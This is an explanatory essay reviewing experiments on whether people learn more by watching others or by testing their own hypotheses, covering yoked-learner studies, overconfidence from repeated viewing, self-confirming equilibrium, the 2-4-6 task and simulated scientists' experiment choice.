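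The length of training may explain part of the difference. In the 2010 study, the active learners' lead on two-feature rules was largest in the early rounds and shrank later. MacDonald and Frank stopped after two rounds, so they may have measured only the early lead. The active learners in the 2010 study also averaged only 75% correct on these rules, the same score the mistaken one-feature rule in the example would get on evenly spread antennas.

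### Moving pucks or watching a replay

Antennas don't move, and each test is separate from the next. Bramley and colleagues studied a more lifelike problem, in which people had to discover hidden properties of moving objects. Four pucks slid around a computer screen, bouncing off the walls and each other. Two were labeled, and participants had to say which of these was heavier, if either, and whether they attracted each other, repelled each other or did neither. Someone guessing would get each question right a third of the time.

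In the first experiment, 20 active learners could drag the pucks with the mouse for 45 seconds. Another 20 people each watched a replay of one active learner's session, including the cursor movements. A third group of 24 watched pucks that nobody touched. Everyone had to answer both questions.

In the second experiment, participants knew in advance which single question they would be asked. There were 40 active learners, 40 replay viewers with the same question as the person in the replay, and 40 replay viewers with the other question.

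| Group | Correct about mass | Correct about force |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: untouched pucks | 46% | 61% |
| First experiment: active | 58% | 73% |
| First experiment: replay | 45% | 63% |
| Second experiment: active | 61% | 73% |
| Second experiment: replay, same question | 50% | 73% |
| Second experiment: replay, other question | 46% | 57% |

Viewers with the same question as the active learners did as well as them on force, so someone else's test can be as useful as one's own. They did worse than the active learners on mass, and viewers with the other question did worse on both.

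The active learners' actions help explain these results. Two coders, who didn't know which question each person was trying to answer, classified more than 2,000 actions. People investigated forces mostly by moving one labelled puck close to the other and holding it there. The coders agreed on 486 such actions in the force rounds and 73 in the mass rounds. People investigated mass by throwing the pucks, knocking them together or shaking them from side to side. Shaking occurred 137 times in the mass rounds and only 4 times in the force rounds. A viewer who wanted to know about forces but watched someone shaking a puck therefore saw little useful evidence.

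Even with the same question, viewers had trouble judging mass. A heavy puck follows the mouse more sluggishly than a light one. The person holding the mouse knows where the puck is supposed to go next, while the viewer finds out only when the cursor moves. Bramley and colleagues think viewers had trouble because they couldn't anticipate the movement. In their data, viewers judged force more accurately when the replay contained more information about it, but this was not true of mass.

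The results for repulsion separate the value of better data from the other benefits of acting. Pucks that repel each other seldom come close enough for anyone to notice the repulsion. People who watched untouched pucks recognised it 53% of the time. Replay viewers in the first experiment, who saw somebody push the pucks together, recognised it 70% of the time, and the active learners 90%. On these figures, about half of the active learners' advantage came from better data, which a watcher could also see, though the improvement for replay viewers was statistically marginal.

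### Predictions that match the watcher's beliefs

Yoked learners may fall behind because of a poor fit, because they are bored, or, as Gureckis and Markant add, because their lack of control distracts them.

Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, tried to give watchers evidence that fit them better in a study of 95 children aged 5 to 7. Most wrongly believed that the amount of water a submerged object displaces depends on its weight or material, when only its size matters. The children saw pairs of spheres and learned which one displaced more water. They all saw the same pairs in the same order, so none of them chose the evidence.

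Children in the active group predicted each result before seeing it, while children in the yoked group saw predictions that supposedly came from another child. Brod and colleagues had actually calculated these predictions with Bayes' rule, starting from the beliefs the watching child had shown in an earlier test. If a child thought that heavier spheres displace more water, the imaginary child began with the same belief and gave it up as the evidence came in.

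| Group | Before | After | Applying the rule to new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own predictions | 45% | 91% | 75% |
| Matched predictions of another child | 41% | 81% | 67% |

The watching children nearly doubled their score, so they had found and corrected a mistake in their world models without choosing a test or making a prediction aloud. This is good evidence against the strong claim. But the improvement depended on the researchers, who had designed 16 of the 26 main comparisons so that a child who believed weight or material determined the outcome would expect the wrong result. A person going about everyday tasks would not provide a series of comparisons so well suited to exposing that mistake.

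Making one's own predictions seems to have helped a little more. The groups' scores after training differed by a statistically significant amount, but their improvements did not, perhaps because many children were close to a perfect score. The matching was also imperfect. In the active group, the calculated predictions agreed with the children's actual predictions about 80% of the time, so the watchers probably saw some predictions they wouldn't have made.

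Brod and colleagues suggest that children who make a prediction think harder about how the result bears on their ideas. They also found that the active children felt more in control, although they had no influence on what they saw. The two groups reported similar motivation, so boredom is a less likely explanation.

An earlier study by Sobel and Kushnir (2006) found a similar result. People tried to work out how coloured lights on a simulated circuit board affected one another, and those who switched the lights themselves were more likely to find the hidden connections than those who only watched the same switching. Sobel and Kushnir proposed that choosing between possible actions draws attention to how actions and outcomes are linked.

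Choosing what to learn about doesn't always help. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* reports no benefit for infants, though it cites preliminary evidence of one in children aged 3 to 5.

Acting and watching can also lead to the same bias. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, people gave too little weight to rewards that arrived late. To test whether this happened because people felt more responsible for immediate results, the researchers had 57 other people each watch 63 of a matched participant's choices before making their own. These observers also gave clearly more weight to immediate feedback than to delayed feedback, so making the choices oneself can't be the whole cause of the bias.

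### Fellow learners and experts

Most of the people being watched in these experiments were learners trying to find something out themselves. An expert at work has different aims. An expert who wants channel 2 and knows that antennas above size 60 receive it can use an antenna of size 90 every time. Ann, who puts the boundary at 40, and Ben, who puts it at 80, both expect that antenna to work, so they learn nothing about their mistakes from watching.

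A fellow learner's tests near the boundary are much more useful for finding errors than an expert's actions, so yoked experiments may make watching look more effective than it would be with an expert. In the puck experiments, the viewers most like people watching an expert were those whose partner had a different question in mind, because an expert pursuing a goal also isn't trying to answer the watcher's question. These viewers were right about force 57% of the time, compared with 73% for viewers whose partner had the same question.

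Some researchers vary the skill of the person watched. In *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning*, participants had to find the better of two images, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. Before each choice except the first, they watched a "superb" or a "bad" demonstrator choose between the same images. They saw the outcomes of the demonstrator's choices in some conditions but not in others.

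This design could test the qualified claim, because the watcher sees few outcomes from the worse image when the other person nearly always picks the better one. But the watcher's own choices are mainly evidence about policy, so the experimenter would also have to ask the watcher to estimate how often each image gives a reward.

*Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior* changed what participants believed about demonstrators' skill by describing some as among the best earlier performers and others as among the worst. In the task, either of two choices could lead to a shock, and the probabilities of a shock varied from block to block, which encouraged participants to look at the outcomes of both choices. This kind of experiment can show how a reputation for skill affects learning, but the experimenter must also vary the expert's record to find out which errors it does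 not reveal.

### From watching to testing

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to choose between watching and testing, and what they see often prompts them to try something. Bramley and colleagues describe an experiment by Stahl and Feigenson (2015) with 11-month-old infants. Infants who had seen an object apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it afterwards, while those who had seen an object roll off an edge without falling were more likely to drop it. The infants noticed something wrong just by watching, then acted on the object in a way that tested the property that had seemed wrong.

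Children also seem to notice when watching has left a question open. According to Gureckis and Markant, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) found that young children played more with a toy if a demonstration of its effects had left it unclear how the toy worked.

MacDonald and Frank studied whether the order of watching and testing matters. One group received a round of random antennas and then designed a round of their own, while another group designed first and received second. The group that received examples first was more accurate overall, designed more informative antennas and spent less time on each training example. MacDonald and Frank suggest that the random examples gave people a hypothesis they could test from their first design onwards.

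One weakness of the comparison is that the people who received examples first had already completed a round of training and a test when they began to design antennas, while the others had no experience. Any kind of practice might have improved the first group's designs. People who designed their own antennas in both rounds did better than people who did so in only one, so the random examples were useful preparation but not a full substitute for designing antennas.

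The best order may also depend on the task. MacDonald and Frank cite a word-learning experiment by Kachergis, Yu and Shiffrin (2013) in which people did better if they chose their own examples first. Those learners may have developed ways of paying attention and remembering that they could still use when someone else chose. In the antenna task, by contrast, a learner needs the particular example that contradicts the current guess.

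A demonstration that shows less can lead people to test more afterwards. In *When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task*, participants watched a predecessor before choosing for themselves. Some saw the predecessor's choices and rewards, while others saw only the choices. Both groups stopped watching at about the same point, but those who hadn't seen the rewards then more often tried options other than the best one they had experienced themselves.

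## Experiments on what people gain from watching and copying

The infants who saw an object apparently pass through a wall then tested the object because they had noticed something odd. Someone who notices nothing odd while watching a skilled performance has no such reason to test anything, so it matters whether watchers know what they have failed to learn.

Experiments on watching and copying measure three outcomes. *Performance* is how well a person does the task. *Understanding* is how accurate their world model is, which researchers can check by asking for predictions about new cases. *Knowledge of one's own limits* is how accurately people predict their own performance. A learner can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, a learner that copies the balancing expert exactly performs well even if it misunderstands what pushes do.

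### Watching the same trick 20 times

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people to test whether watching others perform a skill makes people overestimate how well they could do it themselves. They also surveyed 500 people about learning new skills, and found that 63% looked first for a way to watch others and 72% thought watching was the most effective kind of help.

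In the first experiment, 1,003 people imagined having one attempt at pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. They first spent either 5 or 60 seconds watching a video of the trick, reading instructions or waiting for a page to load. The 60-second video showed the same performance 20 times. Participants then rated their chance of success from 1 (no chance) to 7 (certain).

| Before the rating | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
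|---|---|---|
| Watching | 3.12 | 3.91 |
| Reading | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Waiting and thinking | 2.53 | 2.51 |

Only the extra watching made a clear difference. People who read for a minute felt they had received about as much information as those who watched for a minute, so feeling well informed isn't enough to produce the effect.

A perfect reasoner would gain little from watching the recording again, because it looks the same whether the trick is easy or the performer has practised it for months. Real viewers may notice new details each time, such as the angle of the pull, and could reasonably become a little more confident. Nobody in this experiment tried the trick, so the results don't show whether the extra confidence was justified.

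### Predicted and actual skill

The next three experiments compared people's predicted and actual performance after watching a video once or 20 times. In the first, some of the 193 participants predicted their score for a single dart, and others threw one. In the second, 100 people predicted how well they would do the moonwalk and then attempted it on camera for 100 raters to judge. In the third, 270 people played an online game in which they had to trace a curved path using a track pad that reversed their movements.

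| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 3.17 | 4.51 | 3.57 | 3.34 |
| Online game (0 to 100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Predicted performance rose in all three tasks, while actual performance did not change significantly. The results don't rule out a small benefit, since the 95% confidence intervals include improvements of up to 5 points for darts and 7 points for the game. Even these would be smaller than the rises in predicted performance, about 9 points for darts and 11 for the game.

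A person's world model includes predictions about the results of their own actions, such as where a dart they throw will land. These experiments therefore support a slightly stronger claim than the qualified one. The demonstrations did not correct people's mistakes about their own actions, and repeating the demonstrations made those mistakes larger.

People often recognized their mistake after one attempt. Of those who had watched the moonwalk 20 times, 58% said afterwards that they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched it once.

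### Holding the juggling pins

Kardas and O'Brien then found that repeatedly seeing the trick succeed did little to raise people's confidence unless they could also follow the performer's actions. They showed 400 people the tablecloth video, but cropped out the performer for half of them, leaving only the table and the successful result. With the performer visible, 20 viewings raised people's ratings of how much they had learned from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 7. With the performer cropped out, the ratings rose only from 1.83 to 2.07, which could be chance.

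Viewers could see what the performer did, but not how it felt. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had 145 museum visitors watch the same video 20 times in a row. It showed someone juggling three bowling pins. The visitors rated how much they had learned, spent a minute on one of three activities, and then rated their learning again.

| Activity | Learning, before | Learning, after | Ability, before | Ability, after |
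|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the pins without juggling | 3.06 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| Writing out how the juggler did it | 2.74 | 2.69 | 1.67 | 1.71 |
| Reading the pins' weight and size | 2.92 | 2.79 | 1.74 | 1.80 |

Only holding the pins lowered the visitors' ratings of their ability. Reading that each pin weighed 1.6 kilograms had no clear effect. A learner may therefore be able to discover its overconfidence by taking a small, safe action, without attempting the whole task. However, none of the visitors juggled, so the experiment shows that they became less confident but not whether their judgement became more accurate. Their ratings were also very low to begin with.

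Repeated watching also seems to change how people judge others. In related experiments, people who had watched a successful performance 20 times were more critical of another person's failed attempt than people who had watched it once. Attempting the skill themselves made them less critical, which suggests that they had misjudged the task's difficulty as well as their own ability.

Even a video that teaches nothing can raise confidence. Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, asked people to imagine having to land a small plane because the pilot was incapacitated. Some first watched a silent video of a landing, filmed from behind the pilots, which hid their hands. A retired airline pilot called the video "100% useless". In the first experiment, with 198 people, average confidence in landing without dying was 38 out of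 100 with the video and 29 without it. Both groups rated the expertise needed to land a plane almost equally high, so people can know that a skill is hard and still not apply this to themselves.

Because the hands were hidden, this result is hard to reconcile with the one from the cropped tablecloth video. But Jordan and colleagues compared watching one video with watching none, while Kardas and O'Brien compared 20 viewings with one. A first viewing may make a task easier to imagine, whatever the video shows, while further viewings may add confidence only if the video shows actions to follow.

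### A faster wheel without a better theory

An experiment in Lille measured performance and understanding separately. Students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could place in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and the wheel's speed with each.

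The wheel's speed depends on its *moment of inertia* and its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to turn. But moving the top and right-hand weights outwards shifts the centre of mass and can give the wheel a better start, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

The average speed of the students' final wheels rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement on the first students' wheels.

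After their attempts, the students judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in their moment of inertia and five in their centre of mass. The fifth students had much better wheels than the first but understood them no better, averaging 4.5 correct answers compared with the first students' 4.6. Someone guessing would average 3.3.

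A chain can improve in this way just by keeping what works. Suppose one random change in four makes the wheel faster, and each student keeps a change only if it helps. A student who makes five attempts has a 76% chance of finding at least one improvement, and the next student starts from the better wheel. The real students tended to try arrangements that were more likely to help than random ones.

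This supports the distinction between a good policy and a good world model, but it doesn't show that copying caused the poor understanding. Every student also made their own attempts, and the study didn't compare them with people who made 25 attempts alone. The students were trying to build a fast wheel, so many of their attempts were probably poor tests of how it worked. For example, a student who moves two weights at once can't tell which move changed the speed.

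### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, students could also leave the next person a written theory of up to 340 characters about what made the wheel faster. The wheels improved at a similar rate. The students' understanding again changed little, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than those in the chains without theories.

Many of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a correct idea about the moment of inertia only, 17 about the centre of mass only, and 6 about both. The other 18 received nothing relevant.

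Students with a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels with the weights close to the axle. They understood inertia better than students without a theory, but understood the centre of mass less well. Students with a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The theories seem to have caused this by narrowing what students tried, because students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. A learner given a true but incomplete explanation can end up like the antenna designers who varied only one feature.

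This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not assign the theories at random. The problem also had only two important features, which makes theories look less harmful than they might be elsewhere. Students' gains on one feature roughly offset their losses on the other. In a problem with ten important features, understanding one better is unlikely to make up for neglecting the rest.

### When watching improves performance

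Kardas and O'Brien showed people a single success over and over before they tried something unfamiliar. Other kinds of watching do improve performance. In *Watching to win*, Johanson, Wessels and Friehs (2026) report such a benefit for video games. In *Observation of an expert model induces a skilled movement coordination pattern*, Friedman and Korman (2019) had people watch an expert's hand movements between their own attempts. People developed a skilled pattern of movement within one session, though they usually need long practice to make such movements fast and smooth.

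Those watchers could also improve through practice. Andrieux and Proteau (2016), in *Observational Learning*, came closer to isolating what watching adds. Participants had to knock down three small barriers and hit a target, taking 300 milliseconds for each of the four stages. The stages differed in length, so equal timing didn't come naturally.

Ninety students made 20 attempts without finding out their times. Two groups of 30 then watched 60 recordings of performances ranging from expert to beginner and saw the times for each. A control group read a newspaper or magazine instead. When everyone tried again, ten minutes later and the next day, both watching groups kept the rhythm better than the control group.

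The strong claim is false in this case. All the students had made the same number of attempts, but without feedback they couldn't tell from those attempts which stages were too fast or too slow. Watching helped them correct errors that remained after their own attempts.

The watching group that was told the quality of each performance before seeing it kept the rhythm better than the group that was told afterwards. Knowing in advance helped again in a second experiment, with 60 people and twice as many recordings. Andrieux and Proteau suggest that it helps beginners find the errors in a performance, which beginners usually do badly. In a basketball study they cite, experienced players and coaches were better than novices at predicting whether a free throw would go in.

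### What a visible mistake can teach

Earlier experiments in the same laboratory found that people learned this kind of rhythm better from a mix of novice and expert performances than from either alone. In one experiment, people who watched one expert and one novice also did better after ten minutes than people who watched two experts or two novices, so the benefit came from the difference in skill and not just from seeing two people.

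The reason is similar to the reason why more walks to the left can't reveal the wall on the right. Suppose a watcher doesn't know whether each stage has to take 300 milliseconds or whether only the total of 1,200 matters. A perfect performance fits both ideas, and so would a thousand more. Now suppose the watcher sees stages of 220, 380, 240 and 360 milliseconds. The total is still 1,200, but the typical error per stage, calculated as Andrieux and Proteau do, is:

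√((80² + 80² + 60² + 60²) / 4) ≈ 71 milliseconds

On their scale, this is an intermediate performance. If watchers learn this rating, they can rule out the idea that only the total matters, and they know what to look for in later attempts. They need the rating because they would draw the wrong conclusion if they took the performance for an expert's.

Seeing someone correct a mistake adds information. Suppose a juggler throws a pin too far forward, has to step after it, and throws the next one straighter. The watcher sees what the mistake looks like, what it leads to and how to recover, none of which a flawless performance would show. Records in which an expert takes over from a novice helped small sequence models for the same reason.

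The barrier experiments are better evidence for learning to detect errors than for learning to correct them. Participants saw performances of different quality, but didn't necessarily see anyone fix a mistake. In one experiment, people who had watched both a novice and an expert were also better at estimating how good a performance was, which supports the idea that they had learned to detect errors.

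### When mistakes don't help

Watching mistakes seems to help only if the watcher also knows what a correct performance looks like. In *Observing errors in a combination of error and correct models* (2022), Tang, Oouchida and colleagues taught 30 people to pinch a sponge with a force of 8 newtons. They practised with feedback while watching videos of pinches. In one condition, every video showed the correct force. In the other, half showed pinches that were clearly too weak or too strong.

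In a later test without videos or feedback, people were off by an average of 1.09 newtons after the mixed videos and 1.41 after the correct ones. They had been less accurate with the mixed videos during training, so accuracy during training is a poor guide to how much someone has learned.

A second experiment, with another 20 people, compared watching only incorrect videos with watching only correct ones. This time the average error was 1.68 newtons after the incorrect videos and 1.27 after the correct ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that people may have copied the mistakes when they had no correct example for comparison. But the evidence is weaker here, because improvement did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

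Mixed examples also did not clearly help in a study of surgical training. In *The effect of observing novice and expert performance*, Harris, Vine and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students use a surgical robot to move a ring along a curved wire without the two touching. The students then watched a novice, an expert or one performance of each, while a control group did a word puzzle. Immediately afterwards, the novice-only and expert-only groups performed about equally well, and both did better than the control group. Those who had watched both were not clearly better than the control group. A week later, there were no clear differences between any of the groups, and watching made no difference on two other tasks.

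The mixed video showed only one performance of each kind, whereas Andrieux and Proteau's observers saw 60 performances with ratings. Harris and colleagues scored the students by errors per second, so a student who made the same number of errors over a longer time got a better score. The experiment limits how far one can generalise about mixed examples, but seeing more of them might still help.

Results from school sports vary too. According to the review *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education*, four studies compared watching an expert with watching recordings of oneself. Two found no difference, one found that the expert worked better for volleyball, and one found that the recordings worked better for swimming. In other studies, learners did better at climbing a ladder and at a breaststroke turn after watching skilled demonstrators than after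 watching unskilled ones. Replacing experts with novices is therefore not a reliable way to improve teaching.

### Learning one's own limits from other people's mistakes

Andrieux and Proteau, Tang and colleagues, and Harris and colleagues all measured performance without asking watchers to predict it, so their results don't show whether seeing mistakes also makes people more realistic about their own abilities. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that it might, particularly if people watch someone who is unskilled or still improving. *Enhancing motor imagery practice using synchronous action observation*, a review of research on watching and imagining movements, notes that novices overestimate their accuracy when they imagine a movement. It similarly suggests that seeing a mixture of good and bad performances may help them imagine more accurately what they can do.

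The dart experiment would be easy to adapt to test this. One group could watch an expert throw 20 bull's-eyes, and another could watch a beginner throw ten bull's-eyes and ten misses while gradually correcting their aim. Everyone would then explain why certain throws miss, predict their own score and throw several darts. Their explanations would measure understanding, their scores would measure performance, and the gap between predicted and actual scores would measure how well they know their limits. A third group could watch the expert and then hold a dart for a minute. Comparing this group with the second would test whether watching someone else's mistakes corrects overconfidence as effectively as briefly handling a dart.

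## When testing one's own hypotheses fails

People who had watched the moonwalk 20 times often discovered they were overconfident on their first attempt, which the researchers had asked them to make. A learner that chooses its own tests, however, may never try the one that would correct it, or may run hundreds that all turn out as it expected.

### Beliefs that a learner never tests

Suppose the right-hand corridor in the two-corridor world is an open shortcut, but the learner believes a wall blocks it halfway. Reaching the exit earns 10 points and each step loses 1. If there were a wall, going right would mean taking 2 steps in, 2 steps back and then the 7 steps of the left-hand corridor.

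| Action | Payoff the learner expects | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 − 7 = 3 | 3 |
| Go right | 10 − 11 = −1 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The learner goes left, expects 3 points and gets 3. Its choice makes sense given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them, so it never notices that it could have earned 3 more points on every walk.

Economists call this situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it for games with several players by two conditions:

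- Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about what the others will do.
- Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when all the players follow their strategies.

The players can be wrong about anything that doesn't happen. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the established firm to start a price war. As long as it stays out, it never sees how the established firm would react. A *Nash equilibrium*, the more familiar concept, would also require the firm to be right about the price war. For a learner on its own, the environment takes the place of the other players. By the likelihood argument, the learner can't discover its error from its own walks to the left, just as it couldn't from an expert's.

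A false belief about an untried action can be corrected if it leads the learner to try the action. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace a well-known problem in economic policy to such a belief. The economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may break down when a government tries to exploit them. For example, if unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high, a government may raise inflation to create jobs, but the jobs may not appear once people expect the inflation. The government can discover its mistake because its optimism leads it to try the policy, whereas the learner that imagines a wall is too pessimistic to leave where it is.

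### How much a test is worth

A learner that isn't completely sure about the wall may still have a reason to check. Let p be the probability it gives to the corridor being open, and n the number of walks it has left. If there is a wall, one walk to the right costs it 4 points, because it gets −1 instead of 3. If there is no wall, it gains 3 points on this walk and on every later one. A test is worthwhile if:

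3pn > 4(1 − p)

On its last walk, the learner should go right only if p, its probability that the corridor is open, is above 57%. With 10 walks left, the threshold is about 12%, and with 100 it is 1.3%. A patient learner should therefore test even a corridor it thinks is almost certainly blocked. The learner will keep its error if it is certain the corridor is blocked, thinks only about the next walk, or has few walks left.

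An error can also survive if the learner dislikes acting on probabilities it doesn't know, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) argue that ambiguity aversion tends to stifle experimentation and makes people more likely to get stuck in "certainty traps". Suppose the learner thinks the chance that the corridor is open could be anywhere from 1% to 29%. If it uses the middle value, 15%, a test is worthwhile with 8 walks left. If it plans for the worst case, 1%, a test is worthwhile only with more than 132 walks left.

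Patience also helps less with beliefs about situations that arise only after several unusual steps. If people believed that lightning strikes every thief, one thief could disprove it. The Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws, settled some accusations by sending the accused into a river, in the belief that the guilty were more likely to drown. To test that belief, somebody would have to bring about a crime, an accusation and a trial by river. In theory, even patient and rational learners can keep a false belief of this kind.

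A learner can discover that its belief is wrong by watching somebody who doesn't share it. If the learner sees one person enter the right-hand corridor and come out at the exit, it finds its mistake immediately. Here, a demonstration exposes an error that the learner's own trials would never reveal, which is the reverse of the strong claim.

### The 2-4-6 task

People can also miss a mistake while testing their ideas. The psychologist Peter Wason, in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt sure of it.

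The rule was that the numbers increased. A student who guessed that each number had to be two more than the last might propose 10, 12, 14 and then 1, 3, 5. Wason would say yes each time, and the student would become more confident in the wrong rule. Only 6 of the 29 students found the right rule without announcing a wrong one first.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, disconfirmation, and information in hypothesis testing*, described the students as using a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases that one expects to fit. They disagreed with the common interpretation that the result shows people want to be proved right. Somebody who proposes 10, 12, 14 may be trying to find a mistake, but whether the test can reveal one depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

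Suppose each number is a whole number from 1 to 20. There are 8,000 possible ordered triples, of which 1,140 increase and 16 go up by two each time. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen test of each type contradicts the guess.

| Guess | True rule | Test expected to fit | Test expected not to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by two | Any increase | 0% | 14% |
| Any increase | Up by two | 99% | 0% |

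In the first row, the guess is too narrow, so everything that fits it also fits the true rule. This is the only situation in which a positive test cannot find the error. In the second row, the guess is too broad, and only a positive test can reveal the error.

If the guess and the rule overlap only partly, both types of test can reveal the error, but positive tests usually work better when the rule is rare. Suppose the guess and the rule each cover 10% of all cases, and half of the cases in each are also in the other. A case that the learner expects to fit the rule then proves the guess wrong 50% of the time, compared with about 6% (5% ÷ 90%) for a case that the learner expects not to fit. Somebody with a theory about where to find gold should therefore dig where the theory predicts gold, because most other places have none whether the theory is right or wrong.

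A learner that tries only some of the cases its guess covers can also miss an error that positive tests could find. The antenna designers who varied only one feature made this mistake.

The same reasoning explains why learners that pursue rewards correct their optimistic errors but can keep their pessimistic ones. A learner that chooses an action because it expects the action to succeed is running a positive test of its idea of what succeeds. If the learner is optimistic, that idea is too broad, and the action may fail and expose the error. A pessimistic learner's idea is too narrow, so its successful trials are all consistent with it.

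Examples from someone who knows the rule can help a student whose guess is too narrow, but only if the examples vary. If the student guesses that the numbers must go up by two, seeing that 3, 8, 20 fits would correct the student immediately, while a hundred examples that all go up by two would not.

### Random experiments by simulated scientists

In the 2-4-6 task with numbers up to 20, a student could also choose sets at random. Each random set has about a 14% chance of contradicting the "up by two" guess, so ten of them have a 78% chance of doing so at least once, while ten positive tests have no chance. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman argue in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* that scientists should let their theories influence their choice of experiments less than they do.

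They tested this with groups of 5 or 10 simulated scientists. In each simulation:

1. The researchers create a world of data points, each with 20 or 100 properties. The points form 2, 10 or 30 clusters, so some properties tend to go together.
2. A scientist runs an experiment by choosing one property and setting its value. The world supplies a point with that value, and the scientist records all of its properties or half of them.
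3. The scientist trains a small neural network to compress each record into 3 or 6 numbers and then reconstruct the record from them. This network is the scientist's theory.
4. The scientists share data or theories in one of several ways and continue until the group has 300 observations.

Some scientists chose their experiments at random. Others looked for a result close to an earlier one that their theory explained well (confirmation) or badly (falsification), or one on which two scientists' theories disagreed (a crucial experiment). Another group looked for results as different as possible from earlier ones.

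Dubova and colleagues measured how badly a theory reconstructed the scientist's own data, which is the error a scientist could see, and how badly it reconstructed 10,000 new points from the world. The table compares each strategy's errors with those from random experiments, averaged over 9,060 simulations and adjusted for their settings. A positive number means a larger error than with random experiments.

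| Strategy | Error on own data | Error on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Crucial experiments | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

The scientists who tried to confirm their theories seemed the most successful but had the worst theories. Those who experimented at random had the best theories but seemed less successful than all but the novelty-seekers. Two strategies that mixed disagreement with either confirmation or falsification also led to worse theories than random experiments.

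Dubova and colleagues attribute this to the data each strategy produced. Scientists using any of the theory-driven strategies stayed close to earlier results, so their data was less varied and easier to explain. This is true even of falsification, because a scientist who keeps returning to one known problem may never discover the others. The novelty-seekers collected varied data, but much of it was unlike typical points in the world.

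A few random experiments did not solve the problem. Every theory-driven scientist began with 10 random observations and then chose one in every ten experiments at random. The ranking of the strategies stayed the same in a further test where the scientists' theories were first trained on up to 100 random observations.

A scientist would also have trouble noticing the problem. Among groups that used the same strategy, those with smaller errors on their own data usually had smaller errors about the world too. It is therefore reasonable to compare theories built in the same way by how well they fit their own data. Comparing strategies this way is misleading, because the strategy also determines how hard the data are to explain.

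### How far the simulations apply

The measure of success favours broad sampling. Dubova and colleagues judged each scientist's understanding of the whole world, so a scientist who understood one cluster perfectly got little credit. They acknowledge that a group of specialists might do better if each scientist had to explain only one area.

The networks are also too small to describe a complicated world perfectly. As with Ross and Bagnell's helicopter models, a theory that can't be right everywhere becomes most accurate where most of its data come from. Random experiments spread the data more widely, which helps on a test that covers the whole world. A scientist whose possible theories include the true one would have less need to spread the data.

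I also doubt that the simulated crucial experiments fairly represent real ones, in which rival theories have to predict different outcomes. The simulated scientists look for an earlier point on which two theories disagree, but then reproduce only one of its properties, exactly or approximately. The other 19 or 99 properties can be quite different, so the theories may not disagree about the new point. A physicist planning a crucial experiment would try to control everything that matters to the disagreement.

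Chosen tests clearly beat random ones in some problems. The learner in the skyscraper example needed far fewer chosen questions than random examples, but it knew there was only one boundary. Dubova and colleagues accept that choosing tests can work when the learner starts with accurate knowledge of the problem. Their example is a scientist who estimates average human height by measuring only 16-year-olds. If people of that age are close to the average height, the estimate improves quickly, but if they aren't, the scientist gets a wrong answer.

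Finally, the simulations treat all experiments as equally easy to run, and the researchers choose what to measure. A real scientist can't choose at random from all possible experiments without some idea of which quantities matter. The results are good evidence that learners can miss their own errors when they test their own hypotheses, but weaker evidence that random experiments are the best remedy.

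### False conclusions in unfamiliar games

People playing unfamiliar games seem to combine testing hypotheses with exploring without one. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3. Among the actions meant to gather information, 49% tested a hypothesis and 41% explored something new without one. Most of the information-gathering actions also served a goal in the game, and only 9% of all actions were purely for information.

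The counts of corrected false conclusions, 11 of 15 in 144 runs by people and 451 of 593 in 119 runs by language models with added software, follow strict rules:

- A false conclusion is a belief that the player accepted and that conflicts with how the game works. A tentative guess doesn't count.
- Repeated statements about the same issue, without a break, count once.
- A correction has to replace the same false belief. Winning the level is not enough.

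The researchers applied these rules by comparing what players said and did with the game's source code. They separately counted 79 occasions when players said they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation. These players knew something was missing from their world model, so they hadn't accepted a false conclusion.

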